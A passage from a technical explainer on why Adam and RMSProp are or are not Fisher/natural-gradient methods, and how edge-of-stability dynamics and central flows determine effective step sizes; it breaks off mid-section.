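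One defence is that the empirical Fisher is itself a Gauss-Newton matrix, with the predicted probability as the "output" and −log as the loss. Kunstner and colleagues accept this as formally correct. But a Gauss-Newton matrix is a good approximation only when the term it drops is small, and that term is proportional to the slope of the outer function. The slope of −log is never zero for a probability, so the dropped term need not vanish even at a perfect fit. With squared error, for example, an example with error r contributes (f′)² to the Fisher and r²·(f′)² to the empirical Fisher. As the errors go to zero, the empirical Fisher also goes to zero, while the Fisher approaches the Hessian.

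The other defence, that the two matrices agree near a minimum, holds in the logistic example but requires a model that can reproduce the true label probabilities and enough data to find them. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to data that violated the model's assumptions and found that the empirical Fisher could be badly wrong even at the minimum with many examples. These models classified at least 85% of the examples correctly, against 73% for the correctly specified one, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the matrices agree. Large networks have a different problem because they can fit their training data almost perfectly, which drives every per-example gradient towards zero.

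They also compared the two matrices as preconditioners for linear models, using full-batch gradients. The empirical Fisher worked well on one of the classification datasets, but on a housing-price regression its step sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. These experiments used the full matrix without a square root, so they isolate the effect of the labels and don't test Adam itself.

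Hwang replies that the objection applies to continuous quantities, and that observed labels work well for text because softmax concentrates the probability on a few words. However, the counterexamples include two-class problems, and the approximation needs calibration rather than concentration, meaning that events given a probability of 0.99 should happen 99% of the time. The empirical Fisher was a hundred times too small when a model gave probability 0.99 to a label that was always correct, even though that prediction is highly concentrated.

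### The square root

Natural gradient descent divides by the Fisher, whereas Adam divides by the square root of its estimate of the Fisher. *Second-order Information in First-order Optimization Methods* (2019) calls this "only a slight difference", but *Can We Remove the Square-Root in Adaptive Gradient Methods?* (Lin, Dangel and colleagues, 2024) calls it "a fundamental difference".

The square root makes a large difference to step sizes. Suppose two uncoupled parameters have curvatures 100 and 1, and ν equals the Fisher diagonal. Dividing by ν gives step sizes in the ratio 1 to 100, which offsets the difference in curvature. Dividing by √ν gives a ratio of only 1 to 10, so the first parameter's step size is ten times larger than the second's relative to its stability limit. The root therefore corrects half of the imbalance on a logarithmic scale. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders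 as natural gradient flow* (2026) analyses a linear model at its optimum, where dividing by the Fisher makes the curvature equal in every direction, and contrasts this with Adam's normalisation.

The square root also makes RMSProp's learning rate depend on a parameter's units. Without it, the step would be proportional to g/ν, and the model would move to the same place in any unit because g² scales with the units exactly as the curvature does.

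To be a diagonal Newton method, Adam would need curvature to be proportional to the root-mean-square gradient. *Obliviate* (2026), a paper on removing training data from recommender systems, writes this down as an explicit assumption:

H_jj ≈ c·√E[g_j²]

The Fisher argument gives H_jj ≈ E[g_j²] instead. Both approximations can hold only if all parameters have the same mean squared gradient, in which case the parameters don't need separate step sizes.

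Hwang derives the square root from the use of a moving average. The Fisher matrix changes over the thousand or so steps that ν averages, so gradients from different steps are not directly comparable. The natural gradient's length can still be compared across steps because it doesn't depend on the parameters' units. Its square is gᵀF⁻¹g, which is also the squared length of g/√F when the Fisher is diagonal, so Hwang averages g/√F. But many vectors have that length, and g/√F generally points in a different direction from F⁻¹g, so the argument doesn't show that Adam's step is a natural-gradient step.

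Hwang found that an exponent of 0.5 on ν worked best in a test on a billion-parameter language model. This is good evidence for using the square root, but it fits poorly with the Fisher reading, which would favour an exponent of 1 if ν were an accurate estimate. Hwang suggests that a better estimate might make the root unnecessary.

An alternative derivation of Adam does not use the Fisher matrix. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) fits a running mean and a running variance to each parameter's gradients, and recovers Adam's two averages when β1 = β2 and there is no bias correction. Whitening means rescaling a random quantity to unit variance, which requires dividing by a standard deviation and therefore taking a square root.

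### The discarded off-diagonal entries

The off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix describe how changes in two parameters reinforce or cancel each other. Hwang justifies dropping them by citing Amari and colleagues, who found that in large random networks these entries are smaller than the diagonal ones by a factor of about √n, where n is the size of the matrix.

Small off-diagonal entries can still add up because there are so many of them. For example, an n × n matrix with n = 10,000, ones on the diagonal and 1/√n = 0.01 everywhere else has a largest eigenvalue of about 101. A diagonal preconditioner would allow step sizes up to 2, because each parameter has curvature 1 on its own, but moving all the parameters together is stable only up to about 0.02. If the off-diagonal entries had mixed signs, much of their effect would cancel, so their size alone doesn't determine whether the diagonal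 is enough.

### Squaring a batch average

For one parameter, let μ be the mean of the per-example gradients and σ² their variance. The empirical Fisher's diagonal entry is μ² + σ². The optimiser instead squares the average of B randomly drawn gradients, and the expected value of this square is

μ² + σ²/B

At batch size B = 1, the average squared gradient matches the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. As B grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the squared mean. The table follows two parameters whose empirical Fisher entries are both 1.01. Parameter a has μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, so its per-example gradients mostly cancel when averaged. Parameter b has μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, so its gradients are similar across examples.

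| Batch size | ν for a | B·ν for a | ν for b | Step size of a relative to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.001 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.0001 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 11 | 1.00001 | 9.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.01 | – | 1 | 10 |

Multiplying ν by B recovers the empirical Fisher for parameter a as long as B is far below σ²/μ² = 100, but for parameter b it fails at any batch size much above 1. Because the error differs between parameters, a single correction to the learning rate cannot remove it.

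This problem would disappear if the labels came from the model. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Fishers for Free?*, building on a result of Lin and colleagues. Squaring a sum of gradients produces the individual squares plus cross-products between examples. If the labels are drawn from the model, each example's gradient averages to zero, so the cross-products also average to zero and B·ν is an unbiased estimate of the Fisher diagonal. With observed labels, the mean gradient is nonzero except at a minimum. Consistent with this, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* finds that the second moment of the batch gradient equals the curvature divided by B at the optimum of a correctly specified model.

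In the output layer of a language model, batch size can change how √ν relates to the curvature. In the softmax classifier described earlier, a word's average gradient and its curvature are both proportional to its frequency π, so with very large batches √ν is proportional to the curvature. With single examples, the average squared gradient is proportional to π, because a fraction π of the examples contributes nearly all of it, and √ν is therefore proportional only to √π. A word ten times rarer then gets a step size 3.2 times as large, instead of ten times as large. The change happens at a batch size of around 1/π, or 1,000 examples for a word with frequency 0.1%. *Ember* (2026), which proposes an optimiser for the embedding and output layers, notes that cancelling the effect of word frequency in this way doesn't show that ν equals the model's Fisher matrix.

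Li and colleagues tested whether ν can nonetheless replace the empirical Fisher for ranking parameters by importance. They used ν from the end of training to merge fine-tuned models, prune weights, choose which weights to update, compare tasks and prevent forgetting. Across six settings, ν performed about as well as the empirical Fisher. In most of them, the overall scale of ν has no effect. Scale did matter in a method for preventing forgetting as a network learns successive groups of CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy there was 76.0% with the empirical Fisher, 75.3% with a rescaled ν and 61.5% with the original ν. So ν can preserve a useful ranking of parameters, but a step size depends on more than the ranking, and these tests compared ν with the empirical Fisher, not the true one.

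### Adam against Gauss-Newton

Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, separated these effects experimentally. They compared three ways to scale the gradient: Adam's root-mean-square gradient, the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the square root of that diagonal. They applied each one either to the individual parameters or along the eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton matrix, where the matrix has no off-diagonal entries to ignore. They also varied the batch size.

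Their main positive result concerns linear regression with Gaussian inputs, labels without noise and one example per step. If ν equals its expected value, then for every parameter i

2ℓ·G_ii ≤ ν_i ≤ 6ℓ·G_ii

where ℓ is the current loss. The gradient on an example is its error times its input, so its average square is roughly the average squared error, 2ℓ, times the average squared input, G_ii. The remaining part of ν_i is twice the squared mean gradient, which is never more than 4ℓ·G_ii. It follows that Adam's scaling equals the inverse square root of Gauss-Newton times a factor that depends on the loss, to within a factor of √3 ≈ 1.73. The same bound holds along any other set of axes.

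For two parameters with curvatures 100 and 1, this puts the ratio of their step sizes between 5.8 and 17. Scaling by the inverse of the curvature would give 100, so in this setting the square root changes the ratio more than using observed labels does. The loss factor is the same for all parameters, so it cancels from the ratio, but when the loss falls a hundredfold, every effective step size grows about tenfold, even though the curvature of a linear regression never changes.

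The table summarises their theoretical comparison, with "inverse" and "inverse root" for the two Gauss-Newton scalings.

| Scaling applied to | Full batch | Single examples, linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Individual parameters | Adam beats both on one linear regression | Adam resembles inverse root; either power can be better |
| Gauss-Newton eigenvectors | Inverse solves linear regression in one step; Adam beats it on a non-convex logistic problem | Adam resembles inverse root; inverse has the better guarantee |

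The full-batch regression has two blocks of 50 parameters. In the first, all inputs are identical, so every entry of the Gauss-Newton block is 1, while in the second the inputs are independent. The diagonal is 1 throughout, so scaling each parameter by its diagonal Gauss-Newton entry does nothing. But the largest stable step is 2/50 = 0.04 for the first block and 2 for the second, and Liu and colleagues show that Adam's effective step sizes end up oscillating around these two limits. Adam therefore responds to curvature that is missing from the diagonal it supposedly estimates. They attribute this to the mean gradient in ν, and expect the effect to vanish when variance dominates.

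In the non-convex problem, the model predicts a probability from the square of each weight, and the weights start near zero. The gradient is then proportional to the weight and the Gauss-Newton entry to its square, so dividing the gradient by that entry gives a very large step. A learning rate small enough to keep the first step stable makes the rest of training slow if it cannot rise later. Adam's steps, by contrast, stay bounded. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing a new step length at each iteration would avoid the problem.

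They then trained networks with one hidden layer on four tasks, including CIFAR-10. With small batches, the loss curves for Adam and the inverse root were close on all four tasks, whichever axes they used. This fits the theory, but the learning rates were tuned separately, and similar loss curves don't show that individual step sizes match. Adam also beat inverse Gauss-Newton on a selection task with a one-layer Transformer and batches of 16,384. Liu and colleagues only hypothesise that the equivalence extends to large-scale training.

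### Measuring the distance from the natural gradient

Paka-Hegde (2026), in *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, measured the direction of Adam's complete update, including momentum, on four small problems. For an update Δ, the measure is

γ = √(ΔᵀFΔ) / |Δᵀ∇L|

which does not change if Δ is made longer or shorter.

| Problem | Adam's γ at step 1 | Adam's γ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 10 features | 0.2 | about 1,000 |
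| Linear regression, curvatures spread 27,000-fold | 0.08 | about 100 |
| Logistic regression, 10 features | 1.5 | about 6 |
| Two-layer network, 692 parameters | 3 | about 1,000 |

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, γ is at least 1/√(∇LᵀF⁻¹∇L), and an exact natural-gradient step attains this minimum. Paka-Hegde instead treats γ = 0 as perfect alignment and concludes that Adam drifts far from the natural gradient. In the well-conditioned regression, F is close to the identity, so the minimum is about one over the length of the gradient. Gradients shrink when training succeeds, and if the length falls from 5 to 0.001, the minimum rises from 0.2 to 1,000. Growth in γ is therefore evidence of drift only if it remains after dividing γ by the minimum at each point.

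On the study's small network, Adam reached the lowest training loss of all the methods, while the exact natural gradient oscillated and did worse. Adam's success is therefore weak evidence that it approximates the natural gradient.

### When the Fisher account predicts the step sizes

For the account to work, variance must dominate ν, and the empirical Fisher must be proportional to the true one. If B·ν_i ≈ c·F_ii, with the same c for every parameter, then

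effective step size ≈ η·√(B/(c·F_ii))

At the optimum of a correctly specified model, c is 1. In the noiseless regression, c is between 2ℓ and 6ℓ. A parameter with four times the curvature of another gets half the step size, and at fixed weights a fourfold larger batch doubles all the step sizes.

The constant c often differs between parameters. In the softmax classifier with single examples, c is roughly (1 − p)/p for a word that the model gives probability p when that word is correct. This is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.9, so a well-learned word with p = 0.9 gets a step size about three times as large as its curvature alone would suggest. The formula fails with full-batch gradients, because averaging the gradients before squaring them removes the variance between examples.

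Even where the formula holds, it doesn't account for the stability limit. The Fisher matrix depends only on the weights and the data, so under the formula, doubling η at given weights doubles the effective step size, just as it would if ν reflected only the steepness of the loss. In the noiseless regression, c shrinks with the loss while the curvature stays fixed, so the predicted step size eventually exceeds the largest stable step. The resulting oscillation adds to ν, and the Fisher matrix doesn't include this contribution.

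## How can a gradient-only method find the largest stable step?

An optimiser that computes only gradients can respond to curvature because it starts to oscillate once its effective step size exceeds 2/S. This is easiest to understand in plain gradient descent, where the step size is fixed.

### Gradient descent at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks by full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness throughout. Their main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The sharpness kept rising as long as it was below 2/η. They named this tendency progressive sharpening, and it still has no theoretical explanation. At η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate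 along the most sharply curved direction, moving further each time, as they would in a bowl too narrow for the step size. About 215 steps later, the oscillation was large enough to make the loss spike.

In a bowl, the weights would have diverged, but in the network the sharpness stopped rising and stayed at or just above 200. The loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. To check that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, they ran gradient descent at η = 2/200 and cut the learning rate to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness started rising immediately and levelled off only when it reached the new limit of 300.

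Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found the same pattern in each of eleven small networks, with both squared error and cross-entropy, and in a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text. An optimiser can avoid the limit by taking very small steps, but this is slow. In a VGG network, a standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228 when training followed the gradient almost continuously. Staying stable throughout with a fixed step size would require a value below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training at η = 0.16 took 329 steps.

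Sharpness rises less in very wide networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops near the end of training because the second derivative of the loss shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident.

### Why the oscillation does not diverge

A valley whose width varies along its length shows what a bowl leaves out. Let y be the position along the valley and x the distance from its floor, with the loss

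L(x, y) = ½yx²

The curvature across the valley is y. The slope with respect to y is ½x², which is positive on both walls, so every step of gradient descent lowers y by ½ηx². With η = 1, the stability limit on the curvature is 2. If the optimiser starts at y = 2.1 and x = 0.1, |x| at first grows by about 10% per step, with x alternating in sign. But y also falls, faster as the oscillation grows, and after ten steps it is 1.99. At that point |x| peaks at 0.18 and starts to shrink, because the oscillation has moved the optimiser to a part of the valley wide enough for its step size.

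The same thing happens in general losses, as Damian, Nichani and Lee argued in 2023. Cohen, Damian and colleagues, in the central-flow paper, give a short version of the argument. Let w̄ be the averaged position of the weights, u the direction of greatest curvature, and x the current displacement along it. Then

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS·u + ½x²·∇S

The second term changes sign with x and drives the oscillation. The third contains x², so it has the same sign on both walls. It is a multiple of ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness, so a step down the loss is also a small step down the sharpness. A quadratic approximation of the loss lacks this term and therefore predicts divergence.

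In gradient descent, the step size η is fixed, so S has to adjust to it. An adaptive optimiser can also restore stability by changing its step size.

### The same limit in Adam and RMSProp

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, looked for the same limit in adaptive optimisers, where stability depends on the effective sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H. The threshold is 2 without momentum and (2 + 2β1)/(1 − β1) with Adam's momentum, which is 38 at the default β1 = 0.9. The paper writes this threshold as 38/η because it leaves η out of the preconditioner.

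These thresholds strictly apply only if the preconditioner is constant, so the first experiment used a version of Adam with a fixed preconditioner. The value of ν was taken from the middle of one training run, and the same network was then trained from scratch with that ν. As in gradient descent, the effective sharpness rose to 38 and stayed there, and the ordinary sharpness S mostly stopped rising too.

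They then trained a network with five hidden layers on all of CIFAR-10 with ordinary full-batch Adam. The effective sharpness again settled around 38 at every learning rate they tried and with β2 at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The hardest test is β2 = 0.9, because ν then changes fastest and the frozen version should be least accurate. The result also held for a convolutional network and two wide ResNets. In a comparison of eight adaptive methods, the effective sharpness settled at or just above each method's threshold. It stayed slightly above the threshold for RMSProp and AdaGrad, which have no momentum, and moved back and forth across it for Adam.

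Ordinary Adam differed from the frozen version in that S kept rising even though the effective sharpness levelled off. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues examined 200 steps of training in detail to find out why. At a small learning rate, each crossing of the threshold set off an oscillation, the large gradients raised ν, and the larger ν brought the effective sharpness back down, while S hardly stopped growing. At a larger learning rate, S itself fell after each crossing, as in gradient descent. They speculated that the outcome depends on how quickly ν adapts compared with how quickly the weights move.

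### The feedback in a bowl

A bowl isolates the effect of ν because its curvature is constant. In a bowl with one parameter, RMSProp and Scalar RMSProp are the same algorithm. Suppose S = 200 and η = 0.001. The largest stable step size is then 2/S = 2/200 = 0.01.

The effective step size η/√ν cannot stay permanently above or below the limit of 0.01. When it is below 0.01, x shrinks at every step, so the gradients shrink too, and ν falls as older, larger gradients fade from the average. The effective step size then grows until it exceeds 0.01. At that point x overshoots by more each time, so the gradients grow and ν rises, which reduces the effective step size until it is below 0.01 again.

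It settles where the oscillation neither grows nor shrinks. In this state x jumps from one wall to the same height on the other, so each step has length 2|x|. The gradient always has size S|x|, so √ν is S|x| as well. RMSProp divides one by the other, which makes the length of the step exactly η. Therefore

2|x| = η, so |x| = η/2

√ν = S·|x| = Sη/2

η/√ν = 2/S

With S = 200 and η = 0.001, the parameter bounces between 0.0005 and −0.0005, √ν is 0.1, and the effective step size is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. Doubling η doubles both the oscillation and √ν, so the effective step size stays at 0.01. This result distinguishes adaptation to curvature from adaptation to steepness.

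Suppose the bowl is the cross-section of a valley with a constant slope g along its floor. Scalar RMSProp adds the squares of the slopes along and across the valley, so in the steady state ν = g² + S²x². Stability still requires √ν = Sη/2, so the oscillation's contribution, S²x², makes up the difference between g² and S²η²/4.

| Curvature S | Learning rate η | Slope g along the floor | Oscillation \|x\| | √ν | Effective step size | 2/S |
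|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

In the fourth row, a moderate slope makes the oscillation smaller but doesn't change the step size. In the last row, the slope is steep enough to keep the step size below the limit by itself, so there is no oscillation and the effective step size depends only on gradient size. The change happens at g = Sη/2, so a smaller learning rate makes it more likely that the slope determines the step size.

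The optimiser moves towards the steady state, but not smoothly. Suppose β2 = 0.9, there is no slope, x = 0.0002 and the effective step size is 0.013. The oscillation grows nearly fivefold in four steps before ν is large enough to stop the growth. The effective step size then falls to 0.0086, rises to 0.0113 and falls to 0.0093, closing in on 0.01. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues ran RMSProp in a bowl with S = 1, starting from ν = 1 and η = 2.2, which is above the limit of 2. The parameter oscillated explosively until ν had grown enough to stop it.

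The effective step size can shrink much faster than it can grow. Each step multiplies ν by at least β2, so at β2 = 0.99 the effective step size can grow by at most about 0.5% per step. Doubling it takes at least 138 steps, or nearly 1,400 at β2 = 0.999. But at β2 = 0.99, a single gradient ten times as large as √ν nearly doubles ν, which cuts the effective step size by 29%.

### Two ways back to stability in a network

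In a network, the effective sharpness of Scalar RMSProp, ηS/√ν, can fall because ν rises or because S falls. *Part II* of the central-flow companion site tracks both in a convolutional network trained on part of CIFAR-10, with η = 0.0075 and β2 = 0.99. Early in training, S and the effective step size both grew. Around step 90, the effective sharpness passed 2 and the gradient norm began to spike at regular intervals. During each spike, ν rose and S fell, which brought the effective sharpness back below 2. The oscillation then died down and the cycle began again.

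With β2 = 0.999, ν reacted more slowly. By the end of a spike, ν had risen less and S had fallen more, so the optimiser's stability depended more on lower sharpness. *Part II* also compares the two settings over a longer period. The runs started from the same weights but ended up on very different paths.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues show the same regulation in Mamba, a network for processing sequences, trained with η = 0.005 and β2 = 0.99. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian changed freely during training, while those of the effective Hessian settled at 2. When several directions are at the limit at once, the optimiser oscillates along all of them, and its exact path becomes very hard to predict.

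### Deriving the central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues avoid those details by describing only the averaged path. They call the resulting differential equation a central flow. The derivation is short when one direction is at the limit. Write the weights as w = w̄ + xu, where the displacement x averages to zero and its square averages to σ², the variance of the oscillation. From here on, ∇L and S refer to the averaged position. Averaging the expansion of the gradient removes the term that changes sign:

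average gradient ≈ ∇L + ½σ²·∇S

Squaring the first two terms of the expansion and then averaging gives

average squared gradient norm ≈ ‖∇L‖² + S²σ²

The weights follow the average gradient, and ν moves towards the average squared norm. In continuous time, with one unit of t per step,

dw/dt = −(η/√ν)·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

dν/dt = ((1 − β2)/β2)·(‖∇L‖² + S²σ² − ν)

The division by β2 makes ν adapt instantly when β2 = 0, as it should when the average has no memory.

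Only σ² is still unknown. Experiments show that the effective sharpness stays near 2, so Cohen, Damian and colleagues require that ηS/√ν equal 2 and remain constant. For the ratio S/√ν to stay constant, S must grow at half the relative rate of ν:

(1/S)·dS/dt = (1/2ν)·dν/dt

By the chain rule, dS/dt is the inner product of ∇S with dw/dt. Substituting the two flow equations and ν = η²S²/4, then multiplying by ½β2S², gives

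β2·(⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ − ½σ²‖∇S‖²) = (1 − β2)·(‖∇L‖²/η² + S²σ²/η² − S²/4)

The inner product ⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ measures how fast the sharpness rises as the weights move downhill on the loss. The equation is linear in σ², so it has one solution:

σ² = [β2·⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ + (1 − β2)·(S²/4 − ‖∇L‖²/η²)] / [½β2·‖∇S‖² + (1 − β2)·S²/η²]

The numerator adds two effects that push the effective sharpness up: progressive sharpening, and the decay of ν towards the squared slope of the averaged path. The denominator measures how much each unit of oscillation variance lowers the effective sharpness, both by reducing the sharpness itself and by raising ν. If the numerator is negative, nothing is pushing the effective sharpness above 2, so the oscillation disappears (σ² = 0) and the optimiser leaves the edge of stability.

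In a bowl, ∇S is zero everywhere and ∇L is zero at the averaged position, so the formula reduces to σ² = η²/4, which matches the oscillation of size η/2 found above. When β2 = 1, the terms with 1 − β2 are zero and the formula becomes the one for gradient descent, in which only lower sharpness can restore stability.

The denominator also explains why the learning rate and β2 affect how the optimiser stabilises itself. Raising β2 from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the weight of the ν term tenfold, and doubling η reduces it to a quarter. With either change, the optimiser stabilises itself more by reducing sharpness, as in the runs with β2 = 0.999 and those with a larger learning rate. This supports the earlier guess about how fast ν adapts.

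### The step size 2/S

Rearranging the condition ηS/√ν = 2 gives the effective step size of Scalar RMSProp at the edge of stability:

η/√ν = 2/S(w)

The largest stable step size at the current weights is therefore also the one in use, and finding it costs one gradient per step. The learning rate has dropped out. So has β2. Substituting the result into the flow leaves an equation for the weights alone:

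dw/dt = −(2/S)·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

Here η and β2 appear only through σ², which sets how strongly the oscillation pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The learning rate can therefore still change the step size indirectly, by leading the optimiser to weights with a different S. Because two runs with different learning rates drift to different weights, a fair test of the formula compares each run's step size with 2/S at its own weights, rather than comparing the two step sizes at the same step number.

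When several directions are at the stability limit, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Cohen, Damian and colleagues determine Σ from three requirements: it must be a valid covariance matrix, no eigenvalue of the effective Hessian may rise above 2, and the optimiser may oscillate only along directions whose eigenvalue equals 2. The effective step size is still 2/S.

A step size close to the stability limit can still be a poor choice. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tried resetting the step size of gradient descent to 1/S at every step, which textbooks recommend for quadratic losses. The loss fell at every step, but training was much slower overall than when they kept the step size at its initial value.

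### Testing the flow against real training

The evidence that the effective sharpness stays at 2 comes from measuring it directly. The formula η/√ν = 2/S isn't independent evidence, because its derivation assumes that the effective sharpness stays at 2. The flow also makes further predictions that could turn out wrong, including the size of the oscillation at each moment and the path of the weights over thousands of steps.

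Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested these predictions on six architectures. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on part of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a Transformer and a Mamba network on a synthetic sequence-sorting task. They trained each architecture with squared error and with cross-entropy. In every test they ran the optimiser and its flow side by side from the same initial weights. As a baseline they also ran the stable flow, which sets σ² = 0 in the same equations to describe an optimiser that never oscillates.

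The optimiser and the stable flow separated once training reached the edge of stability. The central flow's weights generally stayed close to the optimiser's, much closer than the stable flow's did, and its network outputs generally matched the optimiser's. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, the average squared gradient norm and the variance of the oscillation. These results are hard to explain if ν reflects only the slope along the averaged path, because the stable flow includes that slope and still fails to follow the optimiser.

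The larger the learning rate, the more the optimiser drifted away from its flow. At very large learning rates, training sometimes diverged midway, which never happened in the flow. The flow was also often inaccurate for networks with max pooling or ReLU units, whose response has a sharp corner at zero. To test the role of smoothness, Cohen, Damian and colleagues gradually changed a network's activation function from GeLU, which is smooth, to ReLU, and the flow became less accurate. This is consistent with the derivation, which requires the curvature to change smoothly over the width of an oscillation.

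Even in smooth networks, the curvature sometimes changed in ways the expansion around w̄ does not capture. The flow then predicted the wrong amount of oscillation, and the errors accumulated. Very large spikes in the gradient could also move the optimiser away from the predicted path. Both problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues could not explain why. This weakness is important because language models and most classifiers train with cross-entropy.

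All the networks were small. Simulating the flow requires third derivatives of the loss and repeated estimates of the leading eigenvectors, and the computation per step grows with the square of the number of directions at the limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues expect the flow to hold for larger networks, since researchers have seen edge-of-stability behaviour on ImageNet and in machine translation. But those observations cover only the effective sharpness, not the rest of the flow.

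### A heuristic argument about averages

The central flow has not been proved rigorously. Its derivation assumes that the oscillation is fast compared with everything else, ignores the small back-and-forth motion in the sharpness, and leaves out one term of the squared gradient that would complicate the formulas. It also leaves the averaging period unspecified. The natural choice is one cycle of oscillation, but the length of a cycle depends on how close the weights were to the valley floor when the sharpness crossed its limit.

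Rigorous results exist for simpler problems. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which gradient descent behaves as it does in networks, and proves why the sharpness ends up just below 2/η. The proof is limited to that function and a fixed step size. The central flow applies to general losses and an adaptive step size, but its support is experimental and it does not cover momentum. Two recent papers, *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) and *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), study Adam directly.

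The effective step size also equals 2/S only on average over time. The optimiser doesn't measure S, and it corrects its step size only after the step has been too large or too small for a while. At any moment the effective step size may be well above or below 2/S. In the bowl, it swung between 0.0132 and 0.0086 before settling near 0.01. In Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues' measurements of RMSProp, the effective sharpness stayed slightly above 2 instead of averaging exactly 2.

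The formula also does not apply before training reaches the edge of stability, which it usually does early. Until then, the effective step size is below 2/S and depends on the slope. With extremely small learning rates, training may never reach the edge. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a convolutional network with Adam at η around 0.000002, and the effective sharpness stayed below its threshold. When they froze ν after 6,000 steps, the effective sharpness quickly rose to the threshold, so the adaptation of ν had been holding it down. They suspect that momentum was the cause, because it can produce large gradients even when the optimiser is stable. In Scalar RMSProp, a slope steeper than Sη/2 would have the same effect without momentum.

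Scalar RMSProp has only one step size, so at the edge of stability the condition ηS/√ν = 2 is enough to determine it. RMSProp has a separate step size for each parameter, and many combinations of them give an effective sharpness of 2.

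## What determines the separate step size of each parameter in RMSProp?

The stability limit doesn't determine RMSProp's individual step sizes, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose their curvatures are 400 and 4, and the slope along one doesn't depend on the value of the other. If their effective step sizes are s₁ and s₂, the effective sharpness is the larger of 400·s₁ and 4·s₂. With s₁ = 0.005, the effective sharpness is exactly 2 for any s₂ up to 0.5.

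If the parameters do interact, a longer step for one can require a shorter step for the other. Suppose the Hessian is

H = [[10, 9], [9, 10]]

Infinitely many pairs of step sizes put the optimiser at the edge of stability, such as 0.105 for both parameters, or 0.154 for the first and 0.054 for the second.

The combination RMSProp uses depends on its past gradients. In the example without interaction, let η = 0.01 and β2 = 0.99, and suppose the second parameter's gradient stayed near 10 for a long time but has just dropped to 0.1. Its ν is still 100, so its effective step size is 0.001. If the gradient stays at 0.1, ν falls by about 1% per step, and after 916 steps it is still twice its final value of 0.01. With Adam's default β2 = 0.999, this takes about 9,200 steps. A run that reached the same weights after a long period of gradients near 0.1 would have a step size of 0.1. Both runs are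 stable, although their step sizes for this parameter differ by a factor of 100.

### Holding the weights still

To remove the influence of history, Cohen and colleagues consider what would happen if the averaged weights stayed fixed while ν and the oscillation kept adjusting. They prove that for any weights and learning rate, there is exactly one ν at which this adjustment stops, which they call the stationary ν. The matrix P that it produces is the stationary preconditioner.

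In the central flow, ν moves towards the average squared gradient, which consists of the squared slope along the averaged path and a part from oscillation. Let g_i be the slope for parameter i, and σ_i² the variance of its oscillation. The optimiser oscillates only along directions whose effective curvature is 2, and a displacement δ in such a direction changes the gradient by Hδ = 2Pδ. For parameter i this change is 2√ν_i·δ_i/η, so ν stops moving when

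ν_i = g_i² + (4ν_i/η²)·σ_i²

Dividing by ν_i gives

g_i²/ν_i + 4σ_i²/η² = 1

The first fraction is the share of ν that comes from the slope, and the second is the share from oscillation. A parameter with zero slope oscillates with a standard deviation of η/2, as in the one-parameter bowl, and no parameter oscillates more than that. The constant β2 drops out of the equation because it affects how quickly ν settles but not the value it settles at.

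Cohen and colleagues checked whether ν gets close to this stationary value during training, when the weights are also changing. They trained a ResNet on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error, η = 0.00002 and β2 = 0.99. Training reached the edge of stability just before step 500. The cosine similarity between the actual ν and the stationary ν later rose to nearly 1 and stayed there. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale and depends mostly on the largest entries, so it could hide large errors in most parameters. But they also plotted ten parameters spaced evenly through the network, and for these the two values also came to match.

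The "actual" ν in this comparison comes from the central flow, and the optimiser's own ν fluctuates around that value. Cohen and colleagues found that ν usually becomes stationary some time after training reaches the edge of stability, and sooner when β2 is smaller. They don't claim to know why ν keeps up with the weights even when β2 is as large as 0.99.

### The stationary preconditioner solves an optimisation problem

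The equation for ν_i can't be solved one parameter at a time, because the size of each parameter's oscillation depends on all the others. Cohen and colleagues prove that the stationary preconditioner is the solution of a convex programme, an optimisation problem in which every local minimum is also a global one:

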